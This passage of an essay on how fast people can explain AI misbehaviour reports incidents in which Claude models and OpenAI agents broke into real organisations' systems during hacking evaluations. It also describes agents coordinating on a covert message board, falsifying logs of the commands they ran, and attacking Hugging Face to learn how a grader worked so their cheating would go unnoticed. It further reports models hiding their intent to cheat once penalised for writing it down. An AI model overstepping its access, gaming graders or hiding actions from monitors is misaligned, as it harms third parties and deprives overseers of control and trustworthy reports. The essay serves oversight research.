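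The review was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and had not examined the models, so their criticism is of the evidence Anthropic presented. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reason the risk is low still matters a great deal for Wiener's question. If it is low because people understand the model, that reason may carry over to a more capable successor, whereas a reason based on the model's limited capability will stop applying as capabilities improve.

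### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

Audits would be easier to judge if developers recorded what they expected a model to do before releasing it. A list of possible misbehaviours isn't enough, because a developer could include every incident by making the list long enough. Attaching a probability to each item would prevent this. A standard way to score such forecasts is

score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

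where *p* is the probability given to an event, and *o* is 1 if it happened within, say, six months and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that a list has 100 items and five of them happen. A developer who gave every item 50% would score 0.25, and one who gave every item 5% would score 0.0475. One who gave 80% to the five that happened and 1% to the rest would score about 0.002.

Someone independent would have to decide what had happened and count any serious incidents missing from the list. The most informative comparison would be between auditors who had examined the model's internals and auditors who had not. Both groups should also have to outperform a forecaster who assumes that the new model will misbehave as the last one did, because Anthropic's system cards had already described the dispositions behind later incidents.

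OpenAI has tried to predict common behaviour before release without examining a model's internals. It had an unreleased model write new replies in about 1.3 million past conversations, and used these to predict how often the model would show 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour after release. For GPT-5.4, it registered the predictions in advance. The predicted rates were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the real ones, though the worst were wrong by a factor of about ten.

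This is an impressive result, but the method cannot detect behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. Anthropic's monitoring of early versions of Mythos Preview found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of responses, or fewer than one in 10,000, so such a method might or might not detect them. The monitoring found clearly dishonest acts, such as planting a security flaw in a program and then presenting it as a discovery, in fewer than one in 500,000, which is too rare for such a method to detect.

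## How long it takes to explain behaviour after the fact

When an audit misses something, people have to explain it afterwards. One of the most detailed attempts concerns four incidents in 2026 in which Claude models, during tests of hacking skill, got into real organisations' computer systems without permission. Anthropic was investigating its own models and had full access to their weights and training data, so the conditions for explaining the incidents were close to the best possible.

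The tests were exercises against invented companies, and an outside firm had built the environment. Anthropic told each model in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a mistake in the setup. Each model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run.

### Finding the runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April. Nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic began looking about three months later, on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and found all three incidents the next day. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything either.

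That first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and was incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a group that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 years of full-time work, and a minute is far too short to review a run of ten hours or more.

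In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. It settled on a harmful plan at about action 67 and carried it out at about action 1,400. If the actions were evenly spaced over a run of at least ten hours, someone reading along would have had about seven hours to stop it, and could have done so without knowing why it was behaving this way.

### What the models wrote

The July account relied mainly on the models' chains of thought, which repeatedly described the real internet as part of a simulation. Anthropic concluded that Claude had believed this, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped by itself after recognising that a target was real.

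Reading the reasoning had already shown that, early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then talked itself into thinking that the internet it was using was simulated, and did not seriously reconsider. It believed this partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged them.

By September Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. To check, its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run by itself and asked whether it came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised the results as real in only three cases, about 1%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers asked the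 copies directly, while in 27% of cases the model in the run hadn't addressed the question. But in the other 72% it had described the results as simulated, so it was misreading evidence that it could read correctly out of context.

The internal research model showed a smaller gap. It had spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether its surroundings were real. It classed 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for a fresh copy.

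The researchers call this biased reasoning, and they also found recklessness. When they later ran an automated monitor on the transcripts, the biased reasoning misled the monitor too. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought, and about 50% when it couldn't.

### Interrupting a run with a question

The next method was to cut off a transcript, insert a question from a person, and see how the model answered. Around the time that Mythos 5 chose its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. This share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model carried out the plan. The answers suggest that the model could recognise the risk when it made the decision but later stopped doing so, which nobody would have guessed from the chain of thought alone.

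Some of the answers contradicted one another. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of cases when the researchers promised that its answer was a private note, and in 13% otherwise. When they asked why it was continuing despite a risk it had admitted, it mostly took the admission back. It said everything was certainly simulated in 56% of these cases, and it stopped or did less in only 7%.

Claude Opus 4.7, the model in another of the incidents, answered quite differently. 89% of its answers described the target as a real company, and 75% claimed that it had permission to be there. When the researchers asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, every answer acknowledged that it had none. But the question partly revealed the answer, so this is better evidence that Opus could identify the problem when prompted than that it had already done so.

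Anthropic also found that small changes in wording affected the answers, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to find out what a model thinks.

### Rerunning the model with different evidence

The third method comes closest to an experiment. Researchers go back to a chosen point in the transcript, change the model's input, and run the model from there many times. If the July account was right that Mythos 5 acted as it did because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it.

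When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the researchers added signs that the environment was real. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%.

The July explanation was partly right. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. A strong suspicion that the system was live had not been enough to stop it.

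Part of the reason may be a kind of momentum. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. The researchers saw the same pattern in the other two incidents they studied in depth.

Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether access was permitted. It went on to interact with the real company's system in about 69% of reruns of the unchanged transcript. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%), but adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was read-only. The two models had done similar things for different reasons, and retraining both to recognise real systems would not have fixed either of them.

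The reruns also spoiled the encouraging part of the July account. When the researchers restarted the internal research model from the point at which it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If every further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it would stop within 100 actions would be

1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

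If the decisions were not independent, it might have gone on indefinitely, and Anthropic does not know whether they were. Someone who read only the original transcript would have seen a model that stops when it learns that a target is real.

Each rerun starts from a transcript already full of the model's earlier conduct, so some of the misbehaviour may come from the model continuing that pattern. This weakness matters less for comparisons between two versions of the same transcript, where the earlier conduct is identical, and most of the revisions to the July account came from those comparisons.

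### Activations and training data

Looking inside the models added less. The researchers used natural language autoencoders to describe the model's activations during 234 actions in which Mythos 5 had called its environment simulated. For 44 of these actions (19%), the descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The researchers also used a tool that measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. With it, they found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in comparable text.

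Both results hint that the model had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic considers them inconclusive by themselves. The 19% can't be interpreted without the rate for a run that really was simulated. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's answers to follow-up questions sometimes mentioned "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing out a justification at the time, so the autoencoder may just have been describing the text.

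The researchers say they trust chains of thought and follow-up answers most because they have the most experience interpreting them. But a familiar method isn't necessarily reliable, and their preference is surprising after July, since they seem to have learned more from the reruns.

The last step was to look for a cause in training. Mild forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut is technically within the rules, appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes across five models. They did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't directly rewarding them. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that it was in a simulation. It was right about being in a simulation, because the websites it was using were mock-ups. In some of these tasks, a fault had also made the intended solution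 unavailable. Anthropic thinks its models may have come to tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

A training experiment gave better evidence. The researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through training and trained a second version from it with more "alignment environments". In one kind, the researchers make a task impossible and reward the model only for accepting this and stopping. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the midway copy averaged about 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with more alignment environments about 2.8.

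Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with a few early environments of this kind. It released a version without them, partly because it suspected that the environments made the model lazy and because its staff found the released version more usable. It now thinks that leaving them out was a mistake and likely contributed to the model's misalignment. The omission explains why training did not remove the behaviour, but not where the behaviour came from. The company found no single root cause and does not fully understand why Mythos 5 was worse than its other recent models.

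The pre-release audits of Mythos 5 had found no sign of misalignment this severe, but they had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. When Anthropic built such an exercise afterwards, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The fault was therefore not rare under the right test, although the figure is probably too high, because another model was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and because Mythos 5 was correct whenever it concluded that this environment was fake.

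The inquiry took between six and seven weeks from the discovery of the first three incidents. Partway through, on 31 August, Anthropic published a preliminary diagnosis that named both problems but left open how far the models had known they were on the real internet. METR has estimated that a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic's inquiry fits that estimate, though it did not find the root cause. The fourth incident has had only a limited assessment. METR has agreed to examine all four independently, initially for eight weeks.

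### OpenAI's agents and the message board

In the attack on Hugging Face, some people at OpenAI had seen parts of the behaviour long before anyone in charge understood it. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but on 12 May one of them left a note for others on a shared internal server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team observed both such messages and forbidden internet access in late May. A second alert came on 27 June. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

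In early July the agents' activity brought the server down. The security team rebuilt it and happened to wipe the message board, without understanding what it was. The agents had a new board by 8 July, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system before OpenAI knew that the agents were its own. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July because of other suspicious activity, and the company made the connection the next day. Someone at OpenAI had noticed the improper communication after about two weeks, but the company didn't learn what it had led to until almost ten weeks after the first note.

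Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and explains why about 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

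This explains why the attack continued for days after the agents had obtained what looks like its target. Two details from OpenAI support this explanation. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. The check that the agents expected did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so the attack gained them nothing.

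But the account of the agents' motives relies heavily on their written reasoning, the kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic in July. METR could not rerun the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had encrypted it after the incident and blocked access even for its own researchers. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but it also rules out the experiments that were most useful in the Anthropic case. A developer may therefore have to choose between containing a model quickly and explaining its behaviour well.

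The records were also less trustworthy, because in about 7% of the transcripts agents had made the log show a different command from the one they ran. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but well-hidden ones would be harder to find.

The investigators also kept correcting themselves. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages was a stage of some project, when it was an agent's name. Their first set of about 285 transcripts came from runs that showed signs of the intrusion. They did not get a fairer basis for estimating how many agents joined in until the third visit, when they received 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI had selected because the agents had used the message board. They used about $400,000 in computing credits, presumably mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read for them. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the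 same model, and METR could not rule out that it had presented some of the evidence misleadingly.

Root causes were outside METR's remit, and OpenAI looked for them itself. It found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks "may have contributed" to the attack. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common, and OpenAI believes they began as a side effect of teaching models to cooperate. These causes are plausible, but a correlation within one training run is weaker evidence than Anthropic's comparison of two versions of a model.

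### Cases with quicker, slower and disputed explanations

OpenAI was much faster to explain why an update had made GPT-4o flatter users. It began releasing the update on 24 April 2025, and by Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. On 29 April it said the cause was too much emphasis on short-term feedback. On 2 May it explained in more detail that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had apparently weakened the training signal that had been limiting flattery.

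OpenAI took only eight days to explain the behaviour, partly because it had changed only a few things and so had few possible causes to consider. It presented its account as an early assessment, without an experiment that separated the effects of the changes. It could withdraw the update without such an experiment because the previous version was available and users could see the difference.

With emergent misalignment the order was reversed, and the cause in training came first. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025) that they had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The researchers knew what had caused this because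 they had done the training themselves. They had also checked that nearly the same training was harmless if the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

Nobody knew how training on bad code could lead a model to express bad opinions. In June, researchers at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in the model that was also active in text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening the feature made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Interpretability research had produced an explanation within about four months, and it was better supported than anything such research contributed to the Anthropic inquiry. The explanation is still partial because it doesn't fully explain why training on flawed code should strengthen that feature.

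The behaviour of systems that people program by hand can also take a long time to explain. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Everyone in the markets noticed this "flash crash" at once, but the two responsible regulators did not publish their explanation until 30 September, 147 days later. They traced the fall to an automated program that was selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It was programmed to keep its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster.

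Each of these programs followed rules that someone had written and could look up. The crash was hard to explain because the programs interacted, and because the records of a whole market had to be pieced together. That explanation did not settle the matter. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London, arguing that his fake orders had contributed to the crash, and economists still disagree about how much each factor mattered. Understanding can therefore take a long time even when the machines involved do not learn from data. The message board may have more in common with the flash crash than with a single odd answer from a chatbot.

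The longest delay in this section did no harm. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, beat the strongest conventional chess program in 2017. Strong players saw at once that some of its moves were unusual, and within about a year they had written about its style. In October 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues published *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, in which they extracted concepts from AlphaZero's activations. They kept the concepts that another network could learn and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. Four grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions.

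Explaining the chess ideas took almost six years, and the grandmasters got example moves rather than an explanation in words. The ideas were as useful in 2023 as in 2017, so the work had no deadline, as with Samuel's checkers program.

### Comparing the delays

Both delays in the table below start at the action. The first explanation is the first published account of how the behaviour came about, even if someone later revised it.

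| Case | Action | Detection delay | Time to a first explanation | Root cause known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models, earliest of the first three incidents | April 2026 | 3 to 4 months | 3 to 4 months; revised after about 5 | No single cause found; one likely contributor |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | About 7 months | About 8 months, preliminary | No |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | About 2 days for Hugging Face, 8 for OpenAI | 46 days | Possible contributors only |
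| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 3 days | 5 days; fuller after 8 | Probably, without a published experiment |
| Emergent misalignment | Reported February 2025 | Not known | About 4 months from the report, partial | Yes, the researchers created it |
| Flash crash (programmed) | 6 May 2010 | Minutes | 147 days | Disputed |
| AlphaZero's chess ideas | December 2017 | At once for the moves | About 1 year for its style, 6 for the taught concepts | Self-play, but not how it led to these ideas |

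These cases are not a random sample, so their average delay would be meaningless. An incident can appear in the table only if someone detected it and cared enough to investigate and publish. The table leaves out the worst delays, those that have not ended, which makes delays look shorter than they are. It also leaves out the thousands of ordinary faults that an engineer explains in an afternoon and never writes up, which makes delays look longer. We can't tell from the table which effect is larger.

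The explanations also differ in quality. Anthropic gave its July account six days after it found the incidents, about as quickly as OpenAI explained GPT-4o, but the reruns later overturned an important part of it. Nobody has published equally thorough tests of the GPT-4o explanation, so a short delay in the table may reflect a lower standard of proof.

These few cases still show that full access to a model and its training data does not guarantee an explanation within days or a root cause within weeks, and that learned systems do not always take longer to explain than programmed ones. The developers detected the break-ins by Claude and by OpenAI's agents only after the harm, so faster detection would have done more to prevent these incidents than faster explanation. The explanations were useful for deciding what to change, as when the reruns showed that Opus 4.7 responded to a lack of permission.

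The table can't show whether delays are growing. For that, someone would have to keep a register of every incident above a fixed level of severity, including unexplained ones, with the dates of the action, its detection and any explanation. People could then compare the median delay from year to year, even if some incidents remained unexplained. For example, if investigators had explained six of ten incidents within 30 days and the other four not at all, the median would be no more than 30 days.

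## Whether understanding can keep pace with the machines

Nobody has recorded how long explanations take from one year to the next, but METR has tracked how fast the machines improve. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the measure, reported a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. A horizon that doubles every *T* months grows in a year by a factor of

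2^(12/*T*)

which is about 3.3 for seven months and about 10 for 3.6 months.

These figures are rough. In January METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A week later METR (2026) published results on a revised set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. That change alone raises the implied yearly growth from about tenfold to about seventeenfold. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so it doesn't show that growth has sped up since January.

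The horizon also describes tasks with answers that a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's models had an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes on the company's own research work. He is probably right that METR's chart exaggerates what models do in practice. But OpenAI's data still show rapid change. The company estimates that the share of two- to four-hour research tasks its agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

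Advances in AI may also speed up further advances. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's central estimate, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

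Understanding has no comparable growth rate. The share of neurons that people can name has risen, but the estimates come from different models and use different criteria. A longer horizon mainly gives people more steps of a model's work to explain, and they may have less written reasoning to help them. It doesn't necessarily make each step harder to explain.

### Less reasoning in writing

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than the layers can provide, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. A chain of thought can be informative because the model needs it on a hard enough problem. A model that learns to do more within one pass through its layers needs to write less.

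Lindsey gives signs of this in Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. They come from comparisons with particular earlier models, so they suggest the direction of the trend but not its speed. A developer might also reverse the trend by training models differently.

Investigators have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write down. Henry searched METR's 91-page report on the attack on Hugging Face and did not find the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". OpenAI's 51-page report didn't use them either. Investigators using the same methods would find it considerably harder to reconstruct a similar incident if the model wrote down much less. Written reasoning also misled Anthropic about its own incidents, so losing it would have some benefit, but people would need something to replace it.

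### Models that interpret other models

If models improve tenfold a year at tasks people can check, the obvious response is to have them do the interpreting. People began with individual neurons. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, a much older model. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron was strongly active and described what they had in common. It then used only that description to guess the neuron's activations in other passages. OpenAI scored each description by how closely the guesses matched the real activations, and most scored poorly.

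The agents in Goodfire's 2026 study wrote much better descriptions of neurons. Describing neurons this way takes little human time per neuron, so computing power is the main limit on how much of a network can be covered. But the descriptions cover the network's parts individually, and somebody still has to work out how the parts combine.

Agents that audit whole models attempt more of the work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the version of Haiku that secretly exploits flaws in scoring models. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it didn't know about the earlier exercise with human teams. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to show an odd habit, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and then applied a natural language autoencoder (which puts activations into words) across the response. Some of the descriptions labelled the habit as a known bias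 of scoring models, so the agent could find the root cause without any training data.

An agent's report counted as a success only if it showed that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not if it just listed odd habits. The autoencoder helped agents connect a habit to what the model had learned, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. It also gave no benefit to agents that could search only the first stage of the training data, because they found the invented documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model".

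The main objection is that people have to trust one machine's account of another. In this exercise, the autoencoder began as copies of the model under investigation, Sonnet 4.6 interpreted its descriptions, and Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two of the researchers marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until Opus agreed with them. This check was reasonable because they knew the right answer, but nobody knows it when auditing a new model, and models from one developer may miss the same things.

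People would find it hard to do without the intermediaries because there is so much output to read. An autoencoder that writes about 500 tokens per description would produce 5 million tokens if it were applied to every token of a 10,000-token transcript. A person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 250 hours to read them. In practice another model would summarise the descriptions, and a person would read the summary.

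People can check the summary themselves if it makes a testable claim. The autoencoder's suggestion about the Russian replies led researchers to faulty training examples, which anyone could read. A short explanation that passes such a test gives people understanding, whoever proposed it. If people learn only that an auditing agent has approved a model, they are relying on the agent's judgement instead of their own.

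This distinction also suggests where models will improve fastest. Developers can train models to predict what happens when researchers switch off a neuron, because the answer can be checked. Deciding which behaviour deserves an investigation takes judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 had nonetheless reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Judgement may therefore be a temporary obstacle, though it is where people have contributed most so far.

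### Reading activations while the model runs

Developers can monitor a model's activations as it works and interrupt it when they find something suspicious, rather than explaining its actions afterwards. This is practical only if reading an activation takes much less computing than running the model. A natural language autoencoder needs too much, because its verbalizer is as large as the model it describes. Checking every token would take very roughly 500 times as much computing as producing it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider such checking infeasible even for a single large training run.

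Probes take far less computation because they need only a weighted sum. A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, also takes fairly little computation to use and doesn't require anyone to choose a single property in advance. To build it, researchers measure how a small change to an activation at one layer would change what the model computes later. Averaging these measurements over many tokens gives one table of numbers (a matrix) per layer. Multiplying an activation by the matrix gives scores for the concepts it may represent.

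Some tokens give very noisy measurements, which spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts activations into clusters, calculates an average for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that work badly. The method still produces one matrix per layer, and it more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They present this as an early, informal result, and it doesn't yet show that such a lens can stop an agent in time.

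OpenAI has given an example of what monitoring could achieve, although it involves written reasoning. According to Henry, the company says the monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team "more than a day before" its agents broke into Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight about an incident its staff had already studied. If it is right, people could have prevented the break-in without explaining it.

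A warning is less useful when people don't know what it means. OpenAI's staff got an alert two weeks before the attack but let the evaluation continue. They knew what the agents were doing but did not understand what it would lead to. Staff could respond the same way to an alarm based on activations, particularly if most of the activity that triggered it turned out to be harmless.

Developers could have the monitor stop the model automatically and let people decide later whether to restart it. This would protect against some harm even if nobody ever found the cause. Live reading therefore shortens the detection delay. It does little to shorten the understanding delay, but it can make a long one safer. It helps with explanation mainly by preserving a record of the activations. Without that record, investigators would have to recreate the activations by running the model again, which they could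 not do for most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

### Models that people can read from the start

Developers could also build models that are easier to understand. In most neural networks, each unit connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI describe training models in which almost all of these connections have a weight of exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. To explain how a model does a task, they removed as many parts as they could while it still did the task well. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

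One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark. The researchers could follow every step. This small part of the network was enough to do the task, and the model failed without it.

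This is human understanding in the full sense, and people could have it before a model acts. But the sparse models took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A company that built its models this way would fall far behind its competitors, so sparse models are unlikely to replace ordinary ones soon. The researchers suggest using them to study particular behaviours instead, and have begun to train translations between the activations of sparse and ordinary models. If these translations are accurate, people could study a readable copy of part of a model without making the whole model sparse.

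Goodfire wants to keep ordinary networks and control what they learn from each example. It proposes to decompose each training step using a sparse autoencoder. Suppose a feature has direction *d* and strength *f* at some token, and training is pushing the activation there by *g*. The effect on that feature is

effect = average over tokens of *f* × (*d* · *g*)

where *d* · *g* means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. If *g* is (1, 2), *d* is (0.6, 0.8) and *f* is 5, the effect at that token is 5 × 2.2 = 11. For a feature with the same strength and the direction (0.8, −0.6), it is −2. Training on this token would strengthen the first feature and slightly weaken the second.

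For a text that does arithmetic in pirate language, such a list would include features for mathematics, pirates and less obvious things such as encouraging language. A developer could then keep the mathematics and reject the rest. Deleting the pirate direction from each training step doesn't work, because the model learns to represent it another way. Goodfire says other algorithms can make the selection, but current ones handle only relatively simple behaviours.

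If this worked for complex behaviour, developers would know what training was about to teach a model. Anthropic could not fully establish a root cause of this kind in weeks of investigation. How much people would understand depends on who chooses what the model learns. Goodfire imagines a language model that watches every training example and decides what to learn from it, guided by a written constitution. People would then know the constitution but not the millions of decisions based on it.

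Training may also make the tools less reliable. If developers use a probe to detect unwanted behaviour and then train the model until the probe no longer detects any, they may have removed the behaviour or taught the model to represent it in a way the probe misses. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a similar problem with written reasoning in March 2025. When they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it largely stopped writing about it but continued to cheat.

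Goodfire used a probe to train a model to produce fewer hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. The probe ran on a frozen copy of the model that training could not change, so the model being trained could not improve its score merely by rearranging its activations. Goodfire reports that hallucinations fell, that the effect lasted through billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is encouraging, but Goodfire sells the approach, and hallucinations are fairly easy to recognise. The result doesn't show that the approach would also work for deception.

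The company also suggests keeping separate tools for training and testing, using ones that need little compute during training and slower, more thorough ones for a final test. This is sensible as long as the tools are independent. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, so a change that makes one tool give wrong results might do the same to the others.

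### Slowing the machines down

The remaining option is to give people more time. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise those limits in stages. According to The Next Web, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Amodei had called for pacing frontier AI development in September, and on 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on how to measure it.

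OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If *p* were always 1/8, the perplexity would be 8, as if the model had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens every time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

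Perplexity is easy to calculate, and it has fallen fairly steadily as models have grown. But Kaplan objected, in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection seems especially serious. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, and can make a model better at such work without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep producing more capable agents, and the gap in understanding could widen even if every company kept to the agreement.

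Anthropic's safety policy uses a different measure, which has proved hard to apply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy's threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon reach this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had read only the public version of its assessment, thought Anthropic had already passed it.

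Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. METR was free to share its broad conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The reason is understandable, but this secrecy is a serious obstacle to a pacing agreement, because companies would have to let someone check the information they most want to protect. They would also have to deal with developers who had not joined, including those in other countries.

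A modest slowdown could still make a large difference. If the time horizon doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, it would grow about threefold in a year instead of tenfold. With fewer new models, fewer explanations would also become outdated before anyone finished them.

But extra time improves understanding only if people use it to study the machines. As The Next Web describes the proposal, a company must show that it has safeguards, which it might do with tests and monitors, without explaining why its machine behaves as it does. To meet Wiener's condition that people understand a machine in time to act, the companies would also have to require explanations. For example, they could agree that no company passes a limit until independent researchers have found the causes of serious incidents involving the previous generation of machines.

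### Measuring both sides in hours

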